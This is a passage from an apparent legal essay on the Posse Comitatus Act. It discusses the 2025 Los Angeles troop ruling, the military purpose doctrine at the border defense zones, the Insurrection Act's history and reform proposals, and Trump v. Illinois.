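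Trainers then told the troops orally that they could do four of the twelve after all: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. These supposedly fell under a "constitutional exception" for protecting federal property, personnel and functions. A witness testified that this instruction came "all the way from the top" of the Defense Department. The department first put it in writing on June 23, in a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that also allowed temporary detention and cursory searches. At trial the government argued that it could send troops even where the military rated the risk as low or nonexistent, because an unexpected threat might develop.

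An email of June 10 is probably the most revealing evidence. In it, a representative of U.S. Army North coached federal police agencies to request troops using the word "protection" when they meant "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" when they meant "surveillance". If an agency could not phrase a request in terms of "protection", the military could not carry it out. According to Breyer, nobody explained to the agencies what protection meant or which functions the troops could lawfully perform.

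The task force answered 64 requests. Until mid-July, its troops went along on about three quarters of ICE's enforcement operations in and around the city. Several operations mattered most to the ruling:

- In Long Beach on June 13, troops and military vehicles closed off a boulevard in two directions while agents from the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) looked for a man who had thrown rocks at a protest.
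- In Mecca, more than 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, over 300 troops with riot shields set up a perimeter around a DEA raid on a marijuana farm. The raid involved only about 200 federal agents, and there was no specific threat.
- At a cannabis farm in Carpinteria, troops helped block a road, because without them the agents would have had to staff the traffic points themselves and the operation would have gone more slowly. A video shows troops physically turning away a woman with a megaphone.
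- At MacArthur Park in Los Angeles, about 80 troops waited in military vehicles, some at traffic control points, while federal agents marched across the park. The plan described the aim as a "show of presence", and nobody resisted.

The MacArthur Park operation also put pressure on the officer responsible for obeying the law, Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the task force. He had objected to an earlier plan for the same park on Father's Day because the park would be crowded and the vehicles would stand in the middle of it. Gregory Bovino, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, responded by questioning Sherman's loyalty to the country. Sherman got the plan changed, but a rule that depends on commanders refusing requests is weaker when officials question their loyalty for refusing.

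On September 2, 2025, Breyer ruled that the government had violated the Act. He cited the blockades and shows of force under the test of military power over citizens. Under the test of pervasiveness, he cited operations in which troops matched or outnumbered the civilian agents. He also relied on the scale of the operations, which top officials had ordered and which went on for months across hundreds of miles. Earlier courts had mostly excused help that was passive and isolated, such as when the Navy transported a prisoner in FBI custody or an Air Force officer reported an unidentified aircraft.

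Breyer found nothing unlawful in guarding federal buildings as such. A Marine at one building had handcuffed a veteran who would not stop when told to, and had held him for about 25 minutes until federal officers arrived, but Breyer thought this too isolated to violate the Act. He also left the Camarillo operation off his list of violations. Crowds there threw rocks and damaged federal vehicles before the agents called for troops, so the claim that the agents needed protection was most believable in that case.

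The evidence is stronger for some operations than for others. Turning a woman away from a road is compulsory power on any reading. But the record did not show whether the Long Beach blockade had stopped anyone, and a court that followed *Bissonette* strictly might want proof that it had. ICE's field office director testified that the presence of troops deterred people from interfering. It is harder to decide whether deterrence by mere presence counts as military power over citizens, and an appeals court could reasonably disagree with Breyer.

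Breyer also found that the violations were willful, as the Act requires. The department had contradicted its own training slides, and the email looked to him like an attempt to get around the law. He held that even if the government sincerely believed in the constitutional exception, a mistaken belief about the law was no excuse. He applied that standard in a civil case and acknowledged that courts sometimes read "willful" more strictly in criminal cases.

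The government relied on two Supreme Court cases from the 1890s to support the exception. In *In re Neagle*, a deputy marshal had shot a man who attacked a Supreme Court justice, and the Court remarked in passing that the president could order soldiers to guard the mail. In *In re Debs*, which grew out of a national railroad strike, the Court wrote that the federal government could use the army to clear obstructions to commerce. Breyer answered that neither case had decided when the president may use soldiers to execute the law, and that *Neagle* did not mention the Act.

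The idea of a protective power has some support in a House report on the 1981 law, which Vladeck's *The Posse Comitatus Act Meets the President's "Protective Power"* quotes. The report includes threats to federal property among the situations in which soldiers may do what the Act otherwise forbids, but it puts them under the heading of activities that a statute expressly authorizes. This helps a president who wants to guard a courthouse but gives little support for sending soldiers along with any federal employee who might meet resistance. Breyer observed that the reasoning behind such escorts would also cover tax agents and workplace inspectors.

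Breyer's injunction barred the Defense Department from using the troops in California for arrests, searches, patrols, traffic and crowd control, and several other police tasks, unless a valid exception applied. It did not order any troops to leave. He described it as essentially an order to follow the training slides in their original form.

Breyer delayed the injunction until noon on September 12, 2025. The government appealed, and on September 4 the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold while it considered the matter, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Newsom v. Trump*. *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2025) then presented the Justice Department's case for overturning the ruling. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit's *Order* (2026) suspended the appeal at California's request until the court had resolved related cases about the Guard in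 California and Oregon. The October ruling removes part of the reason for waiting. Until the appeal resumes, the most detailed application of the three tests comes from a single trial judge, whose ruling does not bind other judges.

### When the purpose is military

None of the three tests applies if soldiers are acting mainly for a military purpose and any benefit to the police is incidental. Under this military purpose doctrine, the armed forces may do things that look exactly like policing. Without some such doctrine the Act would be unworkable, because an Army investigator could not question a civilian who had stolen an Army truck.

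The government's most detailed recent account of the doctrine is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests Outside*, which Deputy Assistant Attorney General William Hyde signed on August 14, 2026. Hyde starts with crimes on military bases, where the law is fairly settled. Attorney General Benjamin Butler wrote in 1837 that a commander may take necessary measures against people who disrupt a post. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit held that the Act does not stop military personnel from acting against civilians who break the law on a base, and the Fourth Circuit agreed in 1987.

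Three later cases applied the doctrine outside military bases. In *Applewhite v. U.S. Air Force* (1993), military agents ran an off-base drug sting on a serviceman and found that his civilian wife was taking part. The Tenth Circuit held that they could detain her long enough to ask whether the civilian authorities wanted to prosecute. The judges thought it would have made little sense to release her at once just because she was a civilian.

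In *United States v. Chon* (2000), civilians stole copper wire, two trucks and other gear from a Navy base. Agents of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service then interviewed people, carried out searches and showed photographs to witnesses off the base. The Ninth Circuit allowed the investigation because the agents were protecting military equipment.

*United States v. Hitchcock* (2002) went further. Military investigators watched a civilian who supplied LSD to people connected with a base. They also helped search his home and seized evidence there. The Ninth Circuit called it "unassailable" that selling LSD to people who might use or resell it on a base affected order there.

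The military interest becomes less direct with each case. In *Chon*, the Navy wanted its own wire back and had to search off the base because the thieves had taken it away. In *Hitchcock*, the court accepted a military interest based on what buyers might do with the drug later. Almost any crime near a large base could affect the base in that way, because soldiers live and shop in the surrounding towns. So far, courts have applied the doctrine to investigations of particular people suspected of particular offenses, which has limited its spread.

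### Arrests just outside the border zones

Hyde's opinion concerned a much larger use of the doctrine. Since April 2025 the Trump administration has turned strips of land along the Mexican border in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas into six "national defense areas", which the military attaches to existing bases such as Fort Bliss. Anyone who crosses the border into one also enters a closed military installation, so soldiers may detain them for trespassing and hand them over to civilian officers. CBS News' *Justice Department expands military's power to detain migrants accused of trespassing* reports that the Justice Department has charged hundreds of people this way, most commonly with two misdemeanors.

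The zones are narrow in places, and some trespassers leave before soldiers reach them. In April 2026 Earl Matthews, the general counsel of the Department of War, asked whether soldiers could follow a trespasser across the boundary and make the arrest there. Hyde replied that the Act did not prohibit this and gave two grounds.

He first relies on the military purpose doctrine. An arrest inside a zone protects military property and keeps order on the installation. He reasons that an arrest a few steps outside serves the same purpose, and *Applewhite*, *Chon* and *Hitchcock* all allowed military agents to act off base.

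The second is a 2015 statute, 10 U.S.C. § 2672, which requires the Secretary to protect the buildings, grounds and property under the department's control. The Secretary may designate military or civilian personnel to enforce federal law for that purpose and to make arrests. He must first decide that they need the power, that they could not protect the property as effectively without it, and that suitable training is available. They may not use a military jail to hold anyone they arrest. Because Congress gave this permission by statute, Hyde treats it as one of the express exceptions to the Act.

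Hyde partly concedes a difficulty with the second ground. Where § 2672 mentions duty outside military property, it refers to civilian officers, and he admits that one could read it as keeping soldiers on the base. He answers that the restriction concerns where the Secretary may station people, so a soldier posted on the base may still step outside briefly to catch an offender. His example is an arsonist who tries to burn military property and crosses the boundary just before a soldier catches him. Hyde also cites a clause that preserves the Secretary's other powers.

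The argument is weak as a reading of the Act, although the arsonist is a persuasive example and few people would want the soldier to stop at the line. The Act requires express authorization, but Hyde shows at most that § 2672 does not forbid soldiers to make arrests off the base. A clause preserving other powers cannot supply that authorization either, because it only keeps powers that already existed. The conclusion therefore has to rest mainly on the first ground.

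There, Hyde considers the objection that protecting the zones serves no real military purpose because they are largely empty land with a few signs. He answers that the 2015 statute covers all property under the department's control, used or not. He adds that intruders could be spying on troops, preparing a terrorist attack or running a drug laboratory, and that soldiers cannot tell who is harmless until they have stopped them. This is a fair reason for stopping people inside a zone, but a weaker one for stopping someone whom soldiers have watched walk in and out again.

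The most obvious objection is that the land is no longer under threat once the trespasser has left, so it is unclear what an arrest protects. Hyde replies in a footnote that the arrest serves as a deterrent, since people would cross the line more quickly if that let them escape arrest. That may be true, but ordinary law enforcement also deters future offenders. If deterrence counts as a military purpose, an arrest three days later in a town thirty miles away would serve it equally well.

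Most of the limits Hyde sets on soldiers' power to arrest come from the facts in the question or from other laws. His reading of the Act does not set a distance or a time at which that power runs out. He assumes that the arrest takes place in the "immediate vicinity" of the zone and that the trespasser left just before soldiers could catch up. He gives no view on arrests far from the trespass in time and place. Soldiers could not have posts mainly off the base, and they would need probable cause. He also assumes, without deciding, that the government created the zones lawfully. Other laws restrict how the government acquires land, and Congress could pass a new restriction or withhold money.

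Chris Mirasola (2026) objects to both the result and the reasoning. In late August, he wrote in *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act* that Hyde's analysis was "unmoored from statute and case law". He accepts that the opinion is limited on its face to the immediate vicinity of the zones, but he worries that its logic reaches further and has dangerous implications for other uses of the military at home.

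On the other side, *Trump's Use Of National Defense Resources To Protect The Border Is Legal* (2026), a partisan opinion piece in The Federalist, treats the controversy as a matter of a few extra steps past a property line. It points out that the same trespassing law protects Fort Bliss.

Both descriptions are accurate, if incomplete, because the arrests Hyde approved are a small addition to those soldiers were already making. But Mirasola has the stronger argument, because lawyers reuse the reasoning in legal opinions. Hyde relies heavily on a 1980 opinion about keeping order among Cuban parolees housed on military bases, and he applies it to long stretches of desert. In January 2021, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Military Support for Customs and Border Protection Along the Southern Border* (2021) approved limited military help with inspecting and observing at the border, and five and a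 half years later the question was how far a soldier could chase someone.

The opinion does not bind courts. In his Los Angeles ruling, Breyer wrote that such opinions deserve no deference, and that the Act still covers policing even if someone can describe it as protecting property. But the office's opinions guide the executive branch, so a commander who follows this one has official assurance that the arrests are legal. A prosecutor would have trouble showing that the commander acted willfully.

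### Who decides what is military

The border zones show how officials can shift the line between help and direct use without changing the Act. Trump declared a national emergency at the border on his first day back in office. Law professor Mark Nevitt explains in WBHM's *Trump expands military use at the southern border* that creating a military zone typically requires Congress's approval, but the emergency let Trump avoid that step. For some of the zones, the Interior Department then made an "emergency withdrawal" of public land and transferred it to the military. Crossing that land without permission became a military trespass, and arresting the person who crossed became a matter of base security. After Hyde's opinion, that purpose could still apply to the person beyond the zone's boundary.

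No outside body had to agree at any point in this sequence that the purpose was military. The Office of Legal Counsel declines to examine whether a given part of a zone has any real military use, so the officials who draw the zones decide. The military expanded the zones in February 2026, in a year when the Border Patrol recorded 81,000 apprehensions in ten months, compared with about two million in all of fiscal year 2023. The administration can reasonably reply that crossings fell because of its measures. But whether crossings rose or fell, the zones would shrink only if the government chose to shrink them.

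The doctrine is supposed to exclude actions that soldiers take to execute the laws. In *Chon*, the Navy's purpose was easy to check because it had owned the wire long before anyone stole it. At the border, the president first directed the military to take "a more direct role" in securing the border, and the land became military afterward as a means of doing so. Defenders would say that guarding a national border is itself a military task, and armies have often done it. But if that is enough, a president can give soldiers a military purpose for enforcing immigration law by describing the enforcement as defense.

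The test would be better if courts asked whether the military interest existed before anyone wanted the help. This would protect the investigators in *Chon* and the soldier chasing the arsonist across the edge of an old base, while making courts suspicious of newly created zones. It would sometimes be too strict, since the armed forces need new land for honest reasons. Requiring Congress to approve the new purpose would resolve most of those cases.

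The Los Angeles email had a similar effect by changing how requests were worded. Agencies that wanted soldiers for "security" and "surveillance" learned to ask for "protection" and "monitoring" instead, and the troops then did work that their own slides had listed as forbidden. AI would make such relabeling even easier, because "security" can describe almost anything an agency might do with a model. Officials could be doing real security work and still be using the model when they copy its weights to keep a backup safe from thieves, run it to check for tampering, or alter it to remove a weakness.

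## The Insurrection Act and other ways around the ban

The Insurrection Act is the main exception Congress has made to the Posse Comitatus Act. When a president invokes it, soldiers may enforce the law openly, so the president does not need to describe policing as protection or base security. The Insurrection Act is a group of statutes that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871, and their current text, in the U.S. Code's *Insurrection* (2021), is only a few hundred words long.

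### What the president must find

Under § 251, the president may send troops to suppress an insurrection against a state's government only if the state asks. The request must come from the legislature, or from the governor if the legislature cannot meet. The president may then use the armed forces and call up the militia of other states, which today means mainly the National Guard. The Brennan Center for Justice describes § 251 as the oldest part of the law and the one presidents have used most often.

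Section 252 lets the president act without a state's request whenever he "considers" that obstruction or rebellion has made it "impracticable" to enforce federal law there through the ordinary work of the courts. Congress passed the original version in July 1861, in the first months of the Civil War.

Section 253 comes from an 1871 law against the Ku Klux Klan, and it also lets the president use troops without the state's consent. It applies when violence or a conspiracy deprives a group of people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect. It also applies when either one "opposes or obstructs" federal law or impedes the course of justice. The Brennan Center points out that this second condition, read literally, would let the president use soldiers against any two people who conspire to break a federal law.

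Few people think Congress meant that. In *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, Braver and Desai (2026) argue from the drafting history that the law places substantial limits on the president. They may well be right, but a commander who receives an order is more likely to read the statute than its drafting history.

Section 254 requires a president who decides to use troops to immediately issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to go home within a limited time, but it does not specify how long. In 1962 President Kennedy issued his proclamation about Mississippi and his order authorizing troops on the same day, so the requirement gives people a warning but hardly restrains the president.

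The Act does not define "insurrection", "rebellion" or "domestic violence", and it does not limit how long troops may stay. The president does not need Congress's approval for a deployment and does not have to notify it. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress rewrote § 253 to cover natural disasters and terrorist attacks, and required the president to notify it when he used the new power. All the governors opposed the change as a presidential seizure of power, according to the Richmond Public Library's *The Insurrection Act*. In January 2008 Congress restored the old wording, which removed both the new powers and the notice requirement.

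### The checks of 1792

The earliest version of the law had firmer limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Calling Forth Act of 1792 let the president call up the militia against people obstructing federal law only if a Supreme Court justice or district judge notified him that they were too powerful for the courts and marshals to suppress. Before calling up the militia, he had to order the insurgents to disperse, and the power had a 30-day limit.

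George Washington met these conditions in 1794 and was still able to respond with overwhelming force when farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a tax on whiskey. The governor declined to use the state militia, so the federal courts asked for help. Washington ordered the rebels to disperse. When they stayed, about 15,000 militiamen from Pennsylvania and neighboring states marched in and restored order.

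When the law Washington had used expired, Congress dropped most of its limits. The replacement used nearly the same words, but it required no notice from a judge and let the president call up the militia before telling anyone to disperse. In 1807 Congress extended the power to the Army and Navy. A president could then use professional soldiers on his own judgment in cases where Washington had needed a judge's notice to call up the militia.

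The judge had a stake in the matter, since people were often resisting his own court's orders. But he did not work for the president, and he knew whether his court could still do its job. His confirmation mattered because other officials had reasons to exaggerate. When a marshal could not control a disturbance, or when local commanders refused him soldiers, he sometimes tried to persuade the president that an insurrection was under way.

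Public anger also limited the use of troops. In 1808 President Jefferson sent regular soldiers against Vermont traders who were defying his embargo on foreign commerce, because the state militia had been reluctant to act against its neighbors. Congress then authorized troops to enforce the embargo even where there was no armed resistance, and the resentment this caused helped end the embargo.

### About thirty uses

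Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center says in PBS's *What is the Insurrection Act* that presidents have invoked the Insurrection Act only about 30 times. She attributes this restraint partly to the Justice Department, which has long treated the law as a last resort. WTOP's *Trump’s Insurrection Act threat stands out against the law’s long history* (2026) finds that presidents typically sent troops when local authorities asked for help against widespread violence. When presidents acted without a request, they were usually protecting people whose rights a state had failed to defend.

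Andrew Jackson, Rutherford Hayes and Grover Cleveland used the Insurrection Act to intervene in labor disputes, and the Brennan Center notes that the troops always helped the employers.

In September 1957, Governor Orval Faubus used the Arkansas National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, even though a federal court had ordered the schools to desegregate. On September 23, President Eisenhower issued a proclamation commanding people to stop obstructing the court's orders. The next day he authorized the Secretary of Defense to federalize the Arkansas Guard "for an indefinite period" and to use regular forces as well. The Guard came under the president's command, and paratroopers escorted the students into the school.

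President George H. W. Bush was the last president to invoke the Insurrection Act, in 1992, after California's governor asked for help with riots in Los Angeles. The riots had broken out when a jury acquitted four police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. Bush sent 4,500 federal troops to reinforce the state's National Guard, according to the Richmond Public Library. At least 50 people had died by the time the riots ended.

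A requirement of state consent would have made no difference in Los Angeles, but in Little Rock it would have let Faubus veto the enforcement of a court order against his own state. Sending troops to Little Rock also reversed some of the harm that the Posse Comitatus Act had done. Congress had stopped marshals from using soldiers to protect Black citizens in 1878, and Eisenhower used the Insurrection Act in 1957 to have soldiers protect Black students. No president has sent troops under the Insurrection Act against a state's wishes since 1965, when Lyndon Johnson had them guard civil rights marchers from Selma to Montgomery, Alabama.

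President Trump came close to invoking the Insurrection Act in early 2026. After a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on January 7, he threatened to use the Act against the protests there. Joseph Nunn, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told WTOP that this would be a "flagrant abuse" of a kind the country had never seen. Walter Hudson, a Republican state representative, says in FOX 9's *As Trump threatened Insurrection Act, Minneapolis Mayor Frey planned for 'succession'* that Trump should have invoked the Act "right off the bat" because the city's mayor was defying federal authority. The mayor, Jacob Frey, planned who would succeed him if federal agents arrested him.

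Vice President JD Vance pushed within the White House to use the Insurrection Act a few days after federal officers in Minneapolis killed a second person, Alex Pretti, according to a New York Times report cited in Alaska Native News' *‘Alarm’ at White House After Vance and Miller Pushed Insurrection Act*. Will Scharf, a lawyer and Trump aide, objected that the law was for putting down armed rebellions. James Blair, then a deputy chief of staff, asked what the Act would give the administration that it did not already have, and nobody had a good answer. As of early December 2026, Trump does not appear to have invoked it.

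This account is secondhand, but if it is accurate, the weak wording of the Act did not matter much. Scharf relied on the ordinary meaning of the law's name, and Blair worried about how soldiers would look on television. Blair's question suggests that a president who has other ways to put troops on the streets has less need to invoke an emergency law and take the blame for it.

### Who decides whether there is an emergency

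For most of American history, judges have let the president decide whether the legal conditions for calling out troops have been met. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a militiaman who had ignored a call-up during the War of 1812 argued, among other things, that those conditions had not been met. Justice Joseph Story wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the decision belonged "exclusively to the President" and was conclusive. The Court reaffirmed this in *Luther v. Borden* (1849).

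The rule made sense in that case, because an army cannot function if every private can dispute the need for a war before reporting for duty. It is less convincing when a governor sues to get the state's Guard back, since soldiers keep obeying orders while the judge considers the case. Story was also interpreting the part of the law that dealt with invasion. Courts are badly placed to assess a foreign threat, but a judge can hear evidence on whether federal agents in Chicago are able to make arrests.

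Courts defer to the president on whether to send troops, but not on everything the troops do once they arrive. The Brennan Center bases this point on *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), in which the Supreme Court held that judges could review the lawfulness of military action. That case concerned a Texas governor who had sent troops into the oil fields, so applying it to a president is a further step, though a natural one.

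The question returned when Trump federalized the California National Guard in June 2025. A panel of three Ninth Circuit judges held that his decision was not "completely insulated from judicial review", as JURIST's *US appeals court allows Trump to keep National Guard deployment in California* (2025) reports. But they deferred to him so much that they let the deployment continue. That fall, another panel relied on their decision when it paused an order against troops in Portland, Oregon. The second panel also relied on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false, according to the Los Angeles Times. Judges who examine the president's factual claims only lightly are likely to miss such errors.

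### How the ban came to limit call-ups of the Guard

In California, Trump had used 10 U.S.C. § 12406 instead of the Insurrection Act. This seldom-used statute lets the president federalize the Guard when there is an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of one, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws" (Somin 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*).

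In October 2025 President Trump used the same statute to federalize 300 members of the Illinois National Guard. He said they would protect immigration agents and federal property around Chicago. He also sent members of the Texas Guard there. A district judge blocked both the federalization and the deployment. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals let the troops stay under federal command but kept the block on deployment, which the government asked the Supreme Court to lift.

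In the lower courts, both sides took "regular forces" to mean civilian federal officers, such as immigration agents, so they disputed whether those officers could cope without soldiers. According to Law Dork, a legal news site, a different reading came from Marty Lederman, a law professor who argued in an outside brief that the phrase means the regular military. The Supreme Court asked both sides to address the point. On December 23, 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, a majority of the justices agreed with Lederman and left the block in place.

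The Court reasoned that if "regular forces" means the military, the president must be unable to execute the laws with the military before he can call up the Guard. That test makes sense only where the military could legally execute the laws, which the Posse Comitatus Act forbids unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. So before a president can use this part of § 12406, he probably needs an exception to the Act, and he must then be unable to execute the laws even with regular troops.

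Before this decision, a president could use § 12406 to call up the Guard where he could not lawfully use the Army, and the Posse Comitatus Act limited only what Guard members did afterward. That Act now also limits the call-up itself. The decision makes this part of § 12406 much less useful to a president who wants to avoid the Insurrection Act, because invoking the Insurrection Act is the most obvious way to get the exception he needs to the Posse Comitatus Act.

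The government had not named any statute that let the military execute the laws in Illinois. It claimed instead that the president has an inherent power to protect federal personnel and property. But executive branch lawyers have long maintained that the Posse Comitatus Act does not forbid such protection because it is not "executing the laws". The Court answered that if they are right, a statute that applies when the president cannot "execute the laws" probably does not cover protection either.

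The order is preliminary, and the Court's conclusions are mostly about what is "likely". The Court expressly declined to decide whether judges can review the president's findings under § 12406 or any other statute, so *Martin v. Mott* remains good law.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. He complained that the Court had ruled for Illinois on an argument the state had given up, after little briefing and no oral argument. This is a fair criticism of how the justices settled such an important question. He also described serious violence, including more than 30 injured officers and a Chicago police dispatch message that no units would respond after drivers rammed a Border Patrol vehicle.

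His reading of the statute is less persuasive. He argued that a president can be "unable" to use the military because the law forbids it, just as a man with a suspended license is unable to drive to work. People do use the word that way, but the Posse Comitatus Act forbids soldiers to police almost everywhere. On this reading, the president would almost always be "unable" to use them, and a law against military policing would give him a standing reason to call up more troops.

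Alito also had stronger objections. Section 12406 is itself part of an Act of Congress, so one could treat it as the express permission that the Posse Comitatus Act requires. He also thought it strange that, under the Court's reasoning, federalized Guard members might be allowed to arrest immigrants but not to guard a building, even though Americans have usually been more comfortable with soldiers as guards than as police.

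Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that "regular forces" probably means the military. He would have ruled against Trump only because the president had not yet determined that the military was insufficient. He imagined a mob about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the local police outnumbered and regular troops too far away to help. He feared the Court's reasoning would stop the president from calling on nearby Guard units even then. He also warned that presidents might respond by using the regular military more. That would be perverse, since the members of Congress who passed the ban in 1878 were worried about the regular Army.

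### The October 2026 ruling

After the Supreme Court's decision, the administration stopped fighting to keep control of the California Guard. On December 31, 2025, the Ninth Circuit let Governor Gavin Newsom take it back, as Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom’s Control* (2025) reports. The government's appeal continued, and the administration later asked to drop it. The same three judges who had let the call-up go ahead in June 2025 refused, and on October 23, 2026, they ruled 2–1 that it had been unlawful.

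Judge Jennifer Sung, joined by Judge Eric Miller, applied the new reading of "regular forces" and found no authority for the military to execute the laws in California. The government had also argued that Los Angeles faced a rebellion. Sung read "rebellion" to mean a violent, armed, organized and open uprising against the government as a whole. The Los Angeles Times quotes her finding that the president's claim was not "within a range of honest judgment". The majority also held that the president had taken over a power the Constitution gives to Congress and violated California's rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

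The phrase about honest judgment matters most for later cases. Under it, the president can still be wrong, but a court can reject a claim that the evidence cannot support. Somin, a law professor who had criticized the June 2025 decision, welcomed the limited deference and the narrow definition of rebellion. He conceded that the ruling had little immediate effect because the troops had left months earlier.

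Judge Mark Bennett dissented over whether the court should rule at all. According to *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), a detailed account from the partisan site RedState, he would have let the government withdraw its appeal in light of the Supreme Court's decision. He objected to a sweeping opinion on constitutional questions that judges could resolve later. UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful*, relaying a report in The Hill, adds that after a withdrawal the case would have continued in the trial court.

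Courts ordinarily let a party drop its own appeal, so Bennett's position followed normal practice. The majority replied that both sides had already argued the case in full and that the judges had begun preparing their decision. It did not accuse the government of bad faith, but it worried that a party could escape an unfavorable precedent by abandoning an appeal, then make the same arguments in the next case. The majority's view seems better here, because without a new ruling, the panel's deferential decision from June 2025 would probably have remained the court's main guidance on how closely judges should check a call-up.

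The decision binds later Ninth Circuit panels, so it will govern any new attempt to federalize the Guard in California. Other appeals courts need not follow it, and it concerns a preliminary order, not a final judgment.

### Routes that need no emergency

A president can avoid most of this law with a governor's cooperation. Guard members in Title 32 status receive federal pay but take orders from their governor, and the Posse Comitatus Act generally does not apply to them. A Guard member might therefore lawfully stop traffic for a drug raid while under the governor's command, but not after the president federalizes the unit.

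The distinction exists because governors answer to the people their troops police, and because states have always used their militias to keep order. This reasoning no longer applies when a governor sends troops to police people elsewhere, because those people cannot vote the governor out.

Washington, D.C., has no governor, and the president commands its National Guard at all times. Unless the president has federalized this Guard, the executive branch considers it a militia and therefore exempt from the Posse Comitatus Act. In August 2025 Trump declared a crime emergency in the city and mobilized about 800 members of the D.C. Guard. States then sent more troops. Glenn reports in *Pete Hegseth Expands National Guard’s D.C. Deployment* that nearly 5,000 troops were in the city by the summer of 2026. About 2,950 remained that fall, roughly two-thirds of them from Southern states. The Pentagon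 says the mission will last until January 20, 2029, unless the president ends it sooner.

On October 29, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved boats, Humvees and marked police cars for these troops. They may provide "perimeter security" for police operations against suspected drug traffickers. Soldiers did much the same at the marijuana farm in Mecca, California, in one of the operations that Judge Breyer found unlawful. The troops may not pursue or arrest suspects, and a federal officer must be aboard each boat to make arrests. The Pentagon therefore still distinguishes, in some form, between indirect assistance and direct use. But Hegseth can change these limits because they are in his own memo.

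A federal judge, Jia Cobb, ruled in November 2025 that the deployment was unlawful. An appeals court lifted her injunction the next month and heard arguments again in October 2026. It had not ruled by early November.

The Department of Homeland Security has considered a way to let Guard members make arrests themselves. In April 2025 its lawyers sent a memo to every state's attorney general. Under the plan, the government would federalize Guard members and then deputize them as immigration officers under 8 U.S.C. § 1103(a)(6), which concerns giving immigration powers to federal employees. The memo became public in August 2026, when the watchdog group American Oversight published *DHS Memo Lays Out Dubious Legal Roadmap for Sidestepping Posse Comitatus Act* (2026). The department responded that it would "let the letter speak for itself".

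The theory has two weak points. The immigration statute refers to employees of the United States in general, which on the usual view is not specific enough to create an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. The plan also begins with federalizing the Guard. If the government did that under § 12406 on the ground that it was unable to execute the laws, *Trump v. Illinois* would now require it to have an exception to the ban first.

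American Oversight warns that the administration could use the theory to put troops near polling places under the pretext of looking for noncitizen voters. This is speculation, and nothing the group reports from the memo mentions elections. But the memo shows government lawyers trying to get around the ban on using soldiers for law enforcement by giving them a second job title. An agency could try the same thing with a ban that covered only its AI security staff.

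The broadest route is the protective power that the government claimed in Los Angeles, an inherent power to guard federal personnel, property and functions that depends on no statute. William Rehnquist, later chief justice, set out the claim for the Justice Department in 1971, when protesters planned to shut down the government in Washington. Breyer rejected it, but the Supreme Court did not settle it in *Trump v. Illinois*. The Court held only that the government had not shown how this power could justify a call-up of the Guard under § 12406.

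To emphasize how much this leaves open, Kavanaugh quoted Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, as saying that a president can use the protective power to send regular troops without federalizing the National Guard. Alito added that Congress stated in a 2002 statute that the Posse Comitatus Act is not a complete barrier to using troops when the president must respond to a "serious emergency" under the Constitution.

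Soldiers must have some protective power, because nobody expects them to stand by while a mob burns a federal courthouse. But a power to protect every federal function could take soldiers wherever a federal agent goes, as Breyer noted about the escorts in Los Angeles. A power limited to guarding particular buildings and people under attack would cover Kavanaugh's example without letting soldiers follow agents everywhere.

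### Reform and the case for discretion

Most reformers would keep the Insurrection Act but restore something like the checks of 1792. Goitein and Nunn's plan for the Brennan Center for Justice would define more clearly when a president may deploy troops and list what the troops may and may not do. Congress would have to approve any deployment longer than seven days, and courts could review the president's decision. According to Protect Democracy's *The Insurrection Act, explained*, a bipartisan group convened by the American Law Institute has also recommended principles for reform, which suggests that the concern extends beyond Trump's opponents.

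Defenders of wide discretion first argue that a president who has to satisfy a detailed legal definition before sending troops may act too late, since a mob like the one in Kavanaugh's example can gather in an hour. The Brennan plan mostly answers this, because the president could still send troops at once and would need a vote only after a week.

They also argue that the president knows more than a judge does. Alito wrote that a court cannot easily judge whether the Army can spare troops for Chicago, because only the president and those under him can weigh that against the country's other military needs. The argument holds for the Army's commitments abroad, but much less for conditions in an American city, where a judge can hear from the police chief as well as from the federal government.

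Little Rock raises a harder objection. Eisenhower acted against a state government that had support in Congress, and the troops had to stay for much longer than a week. Under the Brennan plan, the deployment would have needed a vote in the Senate, where Southern members were skilled at blocking votes. Less than a month earlier, Strom Thurmond of South Carolina had spoken for more than 24 hours against a modest civil rights bill. Unless the plan also limited such delays, a minority of senators could have forced the paratroopers to leave.

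The law of 1792 suggests a way to meet that objection, because it relied on a judge instead of a vote. In Little Rock, a federal court had already ordered the school to admit the students, and the governor was openly obstructing that order. Congress could let troops who are enforcing a court's order stay past the seventh day if the court confirms that it still needs them, and require a vote for every other deployment. Eisenhower could easily have obtained that confirmation, while a president who wanted soldiers in Minneapolis to end protests would have had to go to Congress.

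## How the ban is enforced

A president who uses troops as police without a valid exception breaks the law, but the only sanction in the Posse Comitatus Act is criminal punishment. People who object to military policing have also asked judges to exclude evidence that soldiers gather, award damages to people soldiers harm, and order the troops to stop.

### Prosecution

Only federal prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and they have to prove that the violation was willful.

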